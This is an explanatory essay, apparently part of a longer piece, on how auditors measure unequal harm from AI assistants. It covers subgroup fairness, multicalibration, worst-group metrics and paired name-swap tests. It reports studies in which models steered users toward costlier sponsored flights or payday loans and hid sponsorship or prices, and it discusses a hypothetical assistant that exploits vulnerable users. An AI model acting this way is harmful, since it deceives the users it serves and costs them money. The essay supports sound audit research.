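*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 caps the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist at 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (the power). For harm rates of 6.34% and 2.78%, the formula gives about 535 users per group.

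The gap appears squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the sample. The formula isn't reliable for very small samples, so the last two rows of this table use an exact test instead:

| Comparison | Gap in harm rates | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with 4.5% and 3.5% vulnerable | 0.9 points | About 8,600 |
| Groups with 6% and 2% vulnerable | 3.6 points | About 535 |
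| Users flagged by an imperfect classifier, and the rest | 21 points | About 40 |
| Vulnerable users and others | 89 points | 5 |

With only five vulnerable users and five others, the auditor has about a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But if 4% of users are vulnerable, the auditor would have to assess about 125 random users to find those five, so the small sample saves less work than it seems to.

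The third row uses the auditor's classifier from the earlier example, which makes labelling errors. Even with this poor classifier, the audit needs a much smaller sample than a demographic comparison. If vulnerability is equally common in both demographic groups, there is no gap between them to detect, however large the sample.

### Auditing many overlapping subgroups

Auditors can divide users more finely. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use the term "fairness gerrymandering" for a problem they illustrate with a population divided equally by race and sex. In their example, an algorithm gives a positive result only to black men and white women. Half of each sex and half of each race get a positive result, so a check by race or by sex alone would show no disparity, even though no black woman or white man ever gets a positive result.

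Similar patterns can arise even when no one intends to hide them. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that, in later tests, common methods for making algorithms fair often met the targets for each single trait but substantially violated them for combinations of traits.

In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) found a possible case. They had one language model rephrase questions in the supposed styles of black and white men and women, then asked a second, 7-billion-parameter model to predict people's incomes from the rephrased questions. It was right 60% of the time for the black female style, 75% for the black male style and 70% for both white styles. If each style counts equally, accuracy averages 67.5% for the black styles and 70% for the white ones. Comparing only by race would therefore show a 2.5-point gap and miss the 15-point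 gap between the black female and black male styles. However, no real users took part, and a model's imitation of how black women write may be a caricature.

Kearns and colleagues propose checking a very large collection of subgroups, each defined by a rule that uses recorded traits such as race, sex and disability. For each subgroup, the auditor calculates two numbers. One is its share of the population, *α*, and the other is the difference between its rate and the overall rate, *β*. The algorithm passes if, for every subgroup:

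*α* × *β* ≤ *γ*

where *γ* is a tolerance the auditor chooses. With 18 yes-or-no traits there are already 262,144 ways to combine them, so checking each subgroup separately soon becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is equivalent to a known problem in machine learning, which amounts to predicting the algorithm's decisions from the recorded traits better than a trivial guess could. This is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often work. They used such methods to train a fairer classifier on real crime data, by having one program adjust the classifier while another searched for the worst-treated subgroup.

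A pass guarantees that no sizeable subgroup in the collection has a rate far from the average. A small subgroup's rate can still be far from the average, because the formula multiplies the gap by the group's size. If 4% of all users are vulnerable, the hypothetical assistant's overall harm rate is 4.56%, and the rate for vulnerable users is 85.4 points higher. Multiplying that gap by their 4% share gives 0.034, so the assistant would pass with a tolerance of 0.05, even if the auditor had recorded exactly who was vulnerable. Kearns and colleagues explain that some allowance for small groups is necessary because estimates for them are unreliable.

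Depending on the measure, an auditor could report the same results as almost perfect equality or infinite inequality. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) tested six models on BBQ questions that combine race with gender or with social class. On race-and-gender questions with enough information to answer, one measure of subgroup disparity was 0.02 or less for every model. Another had no finite value for five of the six, because at least one subgroup never got the favourable answer while another sometimes did. When the questions lacked enough information, most models usually gave the correct answer, "unknown", which left few other answers to compare. Rare harms in real conversations would also leave few cases to compare.

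Results for one combination of traits also didn't hold for another. On the race-and-class questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 80% of the time when the answer matched a stereotype and 67% when it contradicted one. On the race-and-gender questions, it did better when the answer contradicted the stereotype, as did four other models. These traits belong to people described in the questions, so the study doesn't measure how the models treat users.

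If the auditor hasn't recorded vulnerability, and it is equally common in every combination of race, sex and age, even a perfect search of the subgroups will find no difference in harm rates. If 12% of men over 70 are vulnerable, their harm rate will be 11.7%, which gives the auditor a useful place to look. But 88% of these men aren't vulnerable, so dividing users by age and sex still hides most of the gap.

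An auditor has to describe a subgroup by something other than the harm being measured. Kearns and colleagues point out that if every possible subgroup were allowed, any imperfect algorithm would be unfair, because the people it got wrong are themselves a subgroup. Likewise, "users the assistant harmed" always have a harm rate of 100%.

### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) extends calibration in the same way. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection. The groups may overlap and needn't involve race or sex, but each must exceed a minimum size, and a program of limited complexity must be able to tell from a person's data whether they belong to it.

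An auditor could use this method to estimate the probability that a conversation will harm the user. The auditor begins with rough scores and searches for a group in which people with the same score are harmed noticeably more or less often than the score predicts. The auditor corrects those scores and searches again, stopping when no group in the collection has a large error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this process ends after a limited number of corrections, and show that multicalibration reduces accuracy by almost nothing.

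The guarantee requires more data as the groups get smaller. The bound on the number of examples is proportional to 1/*γ*^1.5, where *γ* is now the smallest group's share of the population. Extending the guarantee from groups of 4% to groups of 1% therefore multiplies the bound by eight.

The guarantee covers only groups that the data can identify. Suppose the auditor's data include only whether each user belongs to group A or B. If everyone in group A gets a score of 6.34% and everyone in group B gets 2.78%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated in both groups but wrong for every user, since each user's real risk is either 90% or 1%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration may provide no meaningful protection if the recorded attributes can't distinguish the relevant people.

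An assistant that treats vulnerable users differently has to recognise them from something in its input, such as a profile, a phrase or a pattern of replies. An auditor with the full input can see the same evidence, which a table of users' ages and sexes leaves out. Auditors should therefore look for harm in groups defined by what the assistant could see, including odd traits like the favourite colours in the feedback-training experiments. This requires a reliable label for harm and a search method powerful enough to detect the cue. It also fails if the assistant treats everyone the same way and benefits only from those who give in.

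### Protecting the worst-off group

An operator can equalise harm rates by harming the better-off group more, which is known as levelling down. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) avoid this by minimising the highest error rate in any group instead of making the groups equal. They prove that their training methods converge on a solution, and report cases in which minimising the highest error rate gives clearly better results than equalising the rates.

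The worst group's rate is also easier to interpret than a gap, because it is how often people in that group are harmed. But the auditor still has to choose the groups. For the hypothetical assistant, the worst rate is 6.34% if the groups are A and B, but 90% if they are vulnerable users and everyone else.

An evaluation can avoid choosing groups by reporting the worst results, whoever they affect. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 11 models 901 socially sensitive prompts, had three LLM judges score the harm in each reply, and averaged the worst 5% of scores for each model. They conclude that models with similar average harm can differ more than twofold in this worst 5%. Their overall scores give little support for this, since ranking the models by average harm or by the worst 5% produces the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places.

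The worst 5% of prompts is also different from the worst-treated 5% of users. An assistant could give terrible answers to a few prompts that anyone might send, or slightly bad answers to the same people every day. A study of exploitation would have to group the scores by user.

### Finding harmed users without labels

Some researchers have tried to protect groups that nobody has identified. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) examines services such as speech recognition, which may work badly for people with minority accents. If these users leave, the next model trains on less of their speech and serves them even worse. In one simulation, two groups of equal size began with similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds almost nobody from one group remained.

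Their remedy gives more weight to examples on which the model does badly, because a poorly served group will be overrepresented among them. It minimises the model's average loss (the measure of error) under the worst possible reweighting of the data within a certain distance of the original. This guarantees a limit on the loss of any group above a minimum size, even if the developers don't know who is in it. In a test with a text-autocomplete tool, minority users were more satisfied with a model trained this way.

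The guarantee becomes weak for small groups. If the smallest group makes up a share *α* of users, the permitted distance has to be (1/*α* − 1)², which is 16 for a group of 20% and 576 for one of 4%. Any such method has trouble with small groups because a hidden group could include everyone who was harmed, so its harm rate could be as high as the overall harm rate divided by *α*. With an overall rate of 4.56% and a group of 4%, this limit is above 100%, so it doesn't rule out any harm rate. The overall rate would have to be 0.4% or lower to guarantee that no hidden 4% of users has a harm rate above 10%.

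*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) presents a method in which a second model, the adversary, finds the kinds of examples on which the first model does badly and gives them more weight in training. The adversary can use only patterns it can recognise in the data, so it is less likely to give extra weight to random errors. However, it will miss a vulnerable group if nothing in the data distinguishes that group.

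Both methods also need a measure of loss that doesn't rely on users' ratings, because gameable users rate harmful replies highly. Exploited users may stay instead of leaving. For example, a companion chatbot that keeps lonely people talking would collect more and more of their conversations.

An auditor can also find a hidden group by looking at repeated conversations with the same users. Suppose each user has ten conversations, and the auditor can tell which were harmful. If an assistant harmed everyone at random 4.56% of the time, only about one user in 25,000 would have five or more harmful conversations. With the exploitative assistant, almost all vulnerable users would have that many, or about 4% of all users. The two assistants have the same overall harm rate, but the auditor could easily tell them apart without knowing anything about the users.

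This method works best for lasting weaknesses, because a short crisis may affect only one or two conversations. A concentration of harm also doesn't prove exploitation. Someone who asks about extreme diets every day might get ten bad answers from an assistant that gives everybody the same bad advice. But auditors can use the concentration to choose which users' conversations to read, and those may reveal a weakness that nobody had thought to record.

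### The risks of recording vulnerability

Comparing vulnerable users with others requires someone to record who is vulnerable. Even if the operator never misuses this information, a leaked list of lonely, indebted or suicidal users would be valuable to fraudsters. Malgieri and Niklas note that European guidance counts the vulnerability of the people concerned as one of nine signs of high-risk data processing. Asking for consent doesn't fully solve the problem because, according to the guidance, vulnerable people may be "unable to easily consent to, or oppose" the use of their data.

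An auditor can reduce the risk by keeping only the four totals the comparison needs: vulnerable users harmed and not harmed, and other users harmed and not harmed. A program could classify a conversation, add one to the right total and delete the label. But without the labels, the auditor can't later check whether the classifier was right. Following the same users through ten conversations also requires a persistent identifier, even if it isn't a name.

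Volunteers could answer a questionnaire and share their conversations with an independent auditor, but people in crisis or ashamed of their debts may be the least likely to volunteer.

Inventing users avoids the privacy problem. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked people with professional experience in health or finance to create clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The high-vulnerability clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered health and money questions that any user might ask. An LLM judge scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without information about the user and then with a client's profile.

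When evaluated without a user profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". The same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users and 5 or 6 for users with low vulnerability. The models hadn't seen the profiles, so the unequal harm came from identical treatment, not targeting. An evaluator who didn't know the users' circumstances would have missed this harm.

Kempermann and colleagues then added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They tried the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety and those that ordinary users said they were most likely to reveal. Neither set of facts fully closed the gap between the scores with and without a profile. The exact scores depend on the judge, which the researchers did not formally check against human experts.

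Invented users also have only the weaknesses that their creators think of. An assistant trained on millions of real conversations may have found others.

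## Equal rates and unequal harm

A harm rate counts a bad restaurant tip and a ruinous loan as one harmful conversation each. Two groups can therefore have the same rate even if one loses far more than the other. The amount a group can expect to lose per conversation depends on three quantities:

expected harm = harm rate × chance that the user acts on the reply × loss if they do

Anyone who compares only harm rates assumes that the other two quantities are equal across groups. But vulnerable users, by definition, differ from other users in at least one of them.

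### Sponsored flights

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied what assistants do when an advertiser's interests conflict with the user's. They had 23 models from seven families act as travel assistants on a flight-booking site. They asked each model to favour three sponsoring airlines, picked at random for each trial, but didn't require it to. A user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to recommend one of two economy flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other between $500 and $699.

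The model also received a line about the user. High-status users included neurosurgeons, senior lawyers and technology executives, and low-status users included warehouse workers, fast-food workers and single parents. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and user status.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, they recommended it to 64.1% of high-status users and 48.6% of low-status users. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Three weaker models (GPT-5 Mini, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-2.5 7B) recommended the sponsored flight slightly more often to low-status users. When models reasoned before answering, the rate for high-status users rose by 17.5 points. The rate for low-status users fell by 9 points, which was within the margin of error.

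Wu and colleagues report inconsistent figures for Gemini 3 Pro. The paper's introduction gives rates of 74% for high-status users and 27% for low-status users, its main results give 0% for low-status users, and an appendix gives 65% and 8%. Only the appendix figures fit the 37% average and 57-point gap that they also report.

The two groups also had different reasons for travelling. High-status users wanted to go to a concert, take a holiday or see friends, whereas low-status users had urgent problems, such as a relative whose care arrangements had failed. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the purpose of the trip.

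### What the extra money costs

If a needlessly expensive recommendation counts as harm, these rates make high-status users the worse-treated group. But the same overcharge hurts a poor person more. Wu and colleagues allow for this in their formula for a user's utility, a number that represents how good a purchase is for the user:

utility = *V* − *c*/*w*

Here *V* is the value of the product to the user, *c* is its price and *w* is the user's total wealth. Both flights get the user to Mumbai at about the same time, so *V* is roughly the same for both and only the difference in price matters.

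Suppose the sponsored flight costs an extra $200. This lowers the utility of a user with $1,000 by 0.2 and that of a user with $100,000 by 0.002. If the model treats them as low-status and high-status users respectively, and both follow its advice, their expected losses are:

poorer user: 0.486 × 0.2 = 0.0972

richer user: 0.641 × 0.002 = 0.00128

The poorer user's expected loss is about 76 times larger, although the richer user gets the bad recommendation more often. The exact ratio depends on the amounts of wealth in the example, but the poorer user's expected loss is larger whenever the richer user is more than 1.32 times as wealthy (64.1 divided by 48.6). The wealth gap between a neurosurgeon and a warehouse worker is presumably wider than that.

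The real price difference was $500 to $1,000, which could take everything the poorer user has. The formula works badly in such cases because it counts losing all of one's money as only ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it. Economists often use the logarithm of wealth instead. On that measure, the harm to the user with $1,000 from paying an extra $200 is about 0.22, close to the 0.2 above, but the harm from paying an extra $900 is 2.3 instead of 0.9.

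When Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the user had and what commission the site would earn, most became less likely to recommend the sponsored flight as its cost grew relative to the user's wealth. The commission had a less consistent effect. But the adjustment for wealth was much too small to equalise expected losses. In the example, the model would have to recommend the sponsored flight to the poorer user only a hundredth as often as to the richer one, and it would be simpler to recommend the cheaper flight to everyone.

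The models also recommended flights that users couldn't afford. When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average. When the user couldn't afford either, the figure rose to 31.5%.

### Unwanted offers and payday loans

In another experiment, the user asked to book a specific unsponsored flight, and Wu and colleagues recorded whether the assistant mentioned an expensive sponsored one. When the models reasoned, Gemini 3 Pro mentioned it to 93% of high-status users and 66% of low-status users. Two open-weight models showed the opposite pattern. Llama-4 Maverick mentioned it to 31% of high-status users and 53% of low-status users, and Qwen-3 Next to 31% and 55%. Without reasoning, these two models mentioned it to more than 80% of users in each group.

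The harm from such an offer depends on what the assistant leaves out. With reasoning on, Qwen-3 Next omitted the price from 29% of its offers to low-status users and from none of its offers to high-status users. With reasoning off, it omitted the price from 17% and 49% respectively. The group it treated worse therefore depended on a setting that users may not know about. Across all models, about 65% of the offers did not disclose the sponsorship, which could break American advertising law.

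Wu and colleagues also tested ten models on payday loans, which are short-term, high-cost loans for people who urgently need money. They told each model to promote two payday lenders when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. The users were short of rent, needed insulin for a younger brother, or had gambled away their savings. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders in at most 1% of trials, but every other model did so in more than 60%. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next did so in 100% of trials with little or no reasoning.

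Every user in this test was in financial trouble, so the test had no comparison group. We wouldn't have learned much from adding wealthy users, because they can ignore the same recommendation without consequence. Desperation makes people accept these loans and makes the loans profitable. The test therefore comes closer to selective exploitation than the flight experiment does, although the models were following an operator's instruction rather than a habit learned from users' feedback.

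### A replication with twelve models

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on two older OpenAI models from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and on ten open-weight models that were not in it. All ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight more often to high-status users. If status made no difference, this would happen only about once in a thousand times. However, each model had only about 50 trials per group, and only three of the models had statistically significant gaps, of 21 to 24 points.

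The payday-loan result was even worse than in the original study. The open-weight models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted these promotions by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday loans would also count. After reading 30 replies, they estimated that the overcount was below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to support that estimate, because the true rate of miscounted replies could be nearly 10% even if none of the 30 was miscounted.

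They also varied the user's wealth in 1,200 trials with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table combines the rates they measured at a 1% commission with the average price difference of about $750, and assumes that every user follows the recommendation:

| User's wealth | Rate of sponsored recommendations | Expected extra cost | Extra cost as a share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 71% | $533 | 10.7% |
| $50,000 | 78% | $585 | 1.2% |
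| $200,000 | 93% | $698 | 0.3% |

The richest user gets the most bad recommendations and loses the most money. But the user with $5,000 loses a share of their wealth about 30 times as large.

Maier and colleagues also found an easy defence. If the user asked for a neutral table comparing the flights before the assistant chose one, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models and from 53% to zero on the OpenAI models. This protects only people who know to ask, so it would probably do little for the unsophisticated consumers described earlier. Maier and colleagues point out that it also doesn't help someone in financial distress who can't shop around.

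### The same advice for different people

In the flight experiments, the models' replies differed between groups. In the study described earlier, Kempermann and colleagues kept the replies the same and varied the person receiving them. The safety score fell from about 5 out of 7 without a user profile to about 3 for highly vulnerable users.

A language model condensed 2,700 Reddit posts into general questions, and the researchers chose 48 of these questions, on topics such as managing debt and buying a home. Each user profile covered 14 facts, including income and debts. The judge, OpenAI's o3 model, scored each reply based on how likely and how severe the harm would be and whether the reply contained adequate safeguards. Unlike a harm rate, the score therefore accounts for severity.

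A harm rate based on these scores would depend heavily on which scores the auditor counted as harmful. Suppose every answer got the average score for its group. Counting scores of 3 or below as harmful would give a rate of 100% for highly vulnerable users and 0% for everyone else. Counting only scores of 2 or below would give 0% for everyone.

For moderately vulnerable users, scores for health advice fell by about a point, to 4, while scores for financial advice barely changed.

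Adding facts from the profile to the questions helped only a little. With up to five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge without the profile. To choose the facts for each topic, the researchers had ten professionals rank all 14 by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models rank them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The two rankings were very similar, with an average of 4.5 of the top five facts matching for health topics and 3.75 for financial ones. People may reveal more or less in a real conversation than they say they would in a survey.

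Kempermann and colleagues refined the judge's instructions after reading its reasoning on trial examples. They did not formally check the judge against human experts because, they explain, clinicians or financial advisers would need extensive training to score such answers consistently. They treat the similar results across three models and two subjects as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable. But the same judge scored everything, so a consistent bias would also produce similar results. For instance, the judge might lower a score whenever a profile mentions poverty or illness, even if the advice suits that person.

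### Levelling down

An operator could close the gap in the flight experiment by recommending the sponsored flight to 64.1% of low-status users instead of 48.6%. High-status users would gain nothing, and low-status users, who can least afford the extra cost, would pay it more often. This levelling down would satisfy demographic parity just as well as lowering the rate for high-status users.

Attempts to make image classifiers fairer can often hurt everyone. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared 13 training methods, most of them designed to reduce bias, with carefully tuned ordinary training on seven image collections, including photographs of faces and skin lesions. Of 90 combinations of method and collection, 39 performed worse than ordinary training for both groups of people or images, and 29 performed better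 for both. Another 9 helped the worse-served group at the other's expense, and 13 did the reverse.

The size of the gap was a poor guide to whether a method had helped. These are the average accuracies for men and women in two of the tasks:

| Task | Training method | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising wavy hair | Ordinary | 83.8% | 90.5% | 6.8 points |
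| Recognising wavy hair | Penalty for unequal results | 83.2% | 89.1% | 5.9 points |
| Classifying ethnicity | Ordinary | 66.3% | 67.2% | 0.9 points |
| Classifying ethnicity | Random changes to training images | 67.7% | 69.1% | 1.4 points |

The penalty narrowed the gap but made the classifier less accurate for both sexes. Random changes to the training images, such as rotations, made the other classifier more accurate for both sexes but widened the gap. An auditor who looked only at gaps would choose the less accurate classifier both times. The differences are small, but an auditor who compares only gaps in harm rates can make the same mistake.

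Random image changes improved on ordinary training for both groups in all seven collections, so fairness work doesn't have to involve levelling down. Tan and colleagues propose a "no-harm" condition, under which no group may do worse than it did with ordinary training. If *R* is the average error or harm in a group *g*, then:

*R*(new system, *g*) ≤ *R*(ordinary system, *g*), for every group *g*

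This rules out levelling down. However, an assistant that already exploits its users can meet the condition by not changing at all.

### One standard, different rates

Unequal rates can also result from treating everyone by the same standard. Suppose an assistant offers to connect users with a counsellor if they have at least a 25% risk of being in crisis. To keep the example simple, suppose its risk estimates are accurate and each group of 1,000 users contains only two levels of risk:

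| Group | Low-risk users | High-risk users | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 at 5% | 100 at 30% | 7.6% | 30% |
| B | 700 at 5% | 300 at 50% | 18.4% | 50% |

The assistant uses the same cut-off for both groups. Users who aren't in crisis get the offer more than twice as often in group B as in group A, so judging by false positive rates, the assistant seems too quick to interrupt group B. Judging by precision, it seems too quick to interrupt group A instead, because most of the people there who get the offer don't need it.

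Economists and statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to each group depends on what happens to people at the margin, close to the cut-off. Error rates also include people far from the cut-off, so they vary with the mix of risks in each group.

To equalise the false positive rates, the assistant would have to abandon its single cut-off. It could withhold the offer from 177 of the 300 high-risk users in group B, about 88 of whom would be in crisis. Or it could make the offer to about 106 more low-risk users in group A, only five of whom would need it.

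Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, measure this cost as the share of people who get a different decision from the one a single cut-off on their true risk would give:

*η* = average of |*C* − *f*|

*C* is the actual decision and *f* is the decision under the single cut-off, with 1 for an offer and 0 for none. In the example, withholding offers from group B gives an *η* of 177/2,000, or 8.8%, and making extra offers to group A gives 5.3%. In tests on simulated and real data, Biswas and colleagues found that enforcing group parity more strongly often increased *η*. But calculating *η* requires everyone's true risk, which an assistant's developer doesn't know. For their real data, Biswas and colleagues had to substitute predictions from a model that used all the available information.

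Corbett-Davies and Goel go further and argue that parity can leave every group worse off. They use the Broward County data from the COMPAS dispute and suppose that society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime. It is then worth detaining anyone with more than a 25% risk of committing one. The least costly way to equalise false positive rates is to set the cut-off at 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The 2018 version of the paper assigns these two numbers the other way round, but that contradicts its own explanation.)

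With these cut-offs, courts would detain white defendants whose risk was too low to justify it. They would also release some black defendants with a risk above 25%. Because most victims of violence know their attacker, much of the resulting crime would harm black communities. Both groups would do better under the single cut-off. This conclusion assumes that the risk estimates are accurate and that a mistake does the same harm whoever it affects. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different cut-offs could be justified if, for example, detention did more damage to one group.

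A related result covers causal fairness criteria, such as the requirement that a decision would have been the same if the person's race had been different. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) consider a college that wants both successful graduates and a diverse student body. They prove that imposing such a criterion almost always leads to an admissions policy that produces fewer graduates and less diversity than the college could otherwise achieve. One prominent criterion would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

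These objections are strongest for decisions that help some people and burden others, such as detention, admission to college or an offer of counselling. They are much weaker against a rule that limits exploitation. If an assistant stops steering users towards payday lenders when they can't pay their rent, the lenders lose money, but few users in any group lose anything of value.

### Gaps as a diagnosis

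Corbett-Davies and Goel reject parity even as a test for discrimination, because differences in error rates may reflect the groups more than the decisions. A gap is therefore not proof of discrimination, but it can still help an auditor decide where to look, especially if the auditor first works out what gap would result from applying one reasonable standard to everyone.

A travel assistant that weighed the extra cost of a flight against the user's wealth in the same way for everyone would recommend expensive flights more often to high-status users, as most of the models did. The gap in recommendations is therefore weak evidence that the models applied different standards to the two groups, though the standard may still be a bad one.

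The same argument implies that low-status users would get fewer unwanted offers of an expensive flight, but Llama-4 Maverick and Qwen-3 Next gave them more when reasoning. An auditor therefore has a better reason to investigate Llama-4 Maverick's 22-point gap in unwanted offers than DeepSeek-R1's 62-point gap in recommendations. The gap in offers may have an innocent explanation, since the low-status users had urgent reasons to travel and the model may have offered the expensive flight to show them every option. The auditor could check by giving both groups the same reason for the trip.

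DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4.5 Opus had the same instructions, flights and users, so the task alone can't explain why one had a gap of 62 points and the other a gap of 2.

### Severity, ceilings and priority

A developer who doesn't want to aim for equal rates could minimise total harm weighted by severity, set a limit on the harm to any group, or give priority to the people who are worst off. These rules can favour different assistants. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 users are vulnerable, and a harmful reply does 20 units of harm to a vulnerable user and 1 unit to anyone else. The developer can release one of three versions:

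| Version | Harm rate, vulnerable users | Harm rate, other users | Harm to vulnerable users | Harm to other users | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 8% | 8% | 64 | 77 | 141 |
| Some extra care | 5% | 10% | 40 | 96 | 136 |
| Much extra care | 2% | 15% | 16 | 144 | 160 |

The version with equal rates does best on demographic parity, but the version with some extra care causes the least total harm, even though it harms more people.

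Prioritarians give priority to the worst off by counting a unit of harm more heavily when it falls on someone who is already badly off. Moving from some extra care to much extra care spares vulnerable users 24 units of harm but adds 48 units for the others. A developer who counts harm to vulnerable users more than twice as heavily would choose much extra care. A developer who only wanted to minimise harm to the worst-off group, as the worst-group algorithms do, would also choose it, but would accept any amount of harm to other users for even a tiny reduction in harm to vulnerable ones.

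The effect of a ceiling depends on what it limits. A maximum harm rate of 10% for each group would allow the version with equal rates and the version with some extra care. A maximum of 0.5 units of expected harm per user would allow only the version with much extra care, which does an average of 0.4 units of harm to each vulnerable user. A ceiling can rule out every version, whereas the other two rules only rank them and would recommend the least bad of three terrible assistants. But a ceiling gives the developer no reason to reduce harm further once every group is below the limit.

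All of these rules except a ceiling on the harm rate require someone to put a number on severity. This is harder than counting harmful replies, and even counting can be unreliable. When Maier and colleagues had three language models judge the same 1,000 replies in the flight experiment, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. The judges only had to identify which flight the assistant recommended. Deciding how badly a reply would hurt a particular person leaves much more room for disagreement.

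But the developer may not need a precise number. In the example, some extra care gives the lowest total if a harmful reply does 16 to 40 times as much harm to a vulnerable user as to anyone else. An auditor could report this range instead of defending a single figure.

Weighting by severity also doesn't guarantee protection for a small group. Suppose a fourth version harmed 12% of vulnerable users and nobody else. Its total harm would be 96 units, the lowest of all, so a developer who minimised only the total would choose it. Either of the ceilings above would rule it out, provided the auditor had measured vulnerable users separately.

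## Tests that change only who the user appears to be

Vulnerable users might get more harmful replies than others just because they ask riskier questions. A paired test rules out this explanation by sending an assistant the same request twice and changing only the user's apparent identity. Researchers have found that changing the user's name usually has little effect on the reply, but a biography, a stated trait or a summary of earlier conversations can have a large effect.

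### The effect of a cue

Economists tested employers in a similar way long before anyone tested assistants. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out thousands of job applications from invented people. Applicants with names like Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal.

In a test of an assistant, the auditor can add a vulnerability cue to one request in each pair, such as a line in the user's profile about living alone. The effect of the cue is then:

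cue effect = harm rate with the cue − harm rate without it

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 pairs of requests to each of three assistants:

| Assistant | Harm rate with the cue | Harm rate without it | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 2% | +10 points |
| B | 1% | 2% | −1 point |
| C | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Assistant C has no cue effect but is the most dangerous of the three, so auditors should always report both harm rates as well as the difference between them. Assistant B does slightly less harm when the cue is present, as one would hope if it takes extra care with vulnerable people.

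Assistants choose their words partly at random, so even two identical requests can get different replies. Suppose that in 105 of assistant A's 1,000 pairs, only the request with the cue got a harmful reply, and in 5 pairs, only the request without it did. The cue effect is (105 − 5)/1,000, or 10 percentage points. If both numbers were 105, the assistant's replies would be inconsistent, but the cue would have no overall effect.

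The measured effect also depends on which requests the test includes. For example, a companion chatbot might plead with lonely users only when they say goodnight. If a cue that the user is lonely raises the harm rate by 90 percentage points on goodnight messages, but those messages make up only 1% of the test, the overall cue effect is 0.9 points. An auditor looking for exploitation should include requests where there is something to gain from exploiting the user's weakness, and report those results separately.

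A cue effect doesn't show why the assistant reacts to the cue. To find out, the auditor could run each pair with and without a benefit to the operator, such as a sales commission. If the cue adds ten points of harm with a commission and none without one, exploitation is a much more likely explanation than poor service.

The paired test is a simple relative of counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. They consider a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For an assistant, let *H*(a) be 1 if it would harm a given user as a member of group a, and *H*(b) be 1 if it would harm the same user as a member of group b. For users in group a with characteristics *x*, counterfactual fairness requires:

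P(*H*(a) = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = a) = P(*H*(b) = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = a)

If a woman who grew up speaking Vietnamese had grown up speaking English, she would probably write differently and might have a different job. Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness includes these changes, while a paired test changes only a label, such as her name, and keeps the rest of the request the same. An assistant that gives worse answers to clumsy English could therefore pass every name-swap test and still be counterfactually unfair to her.

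### Swapping names

OpenAI has run a very large test of this type on its own models. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the users had different names. They tested six models, using names that suggested a gender or one of four races. The 1.1 million messages covered 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or a CV, which made up about 30% of requests. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

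GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, scored replies from a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and tone. The scores showed no statistically significant differences by gender or race.

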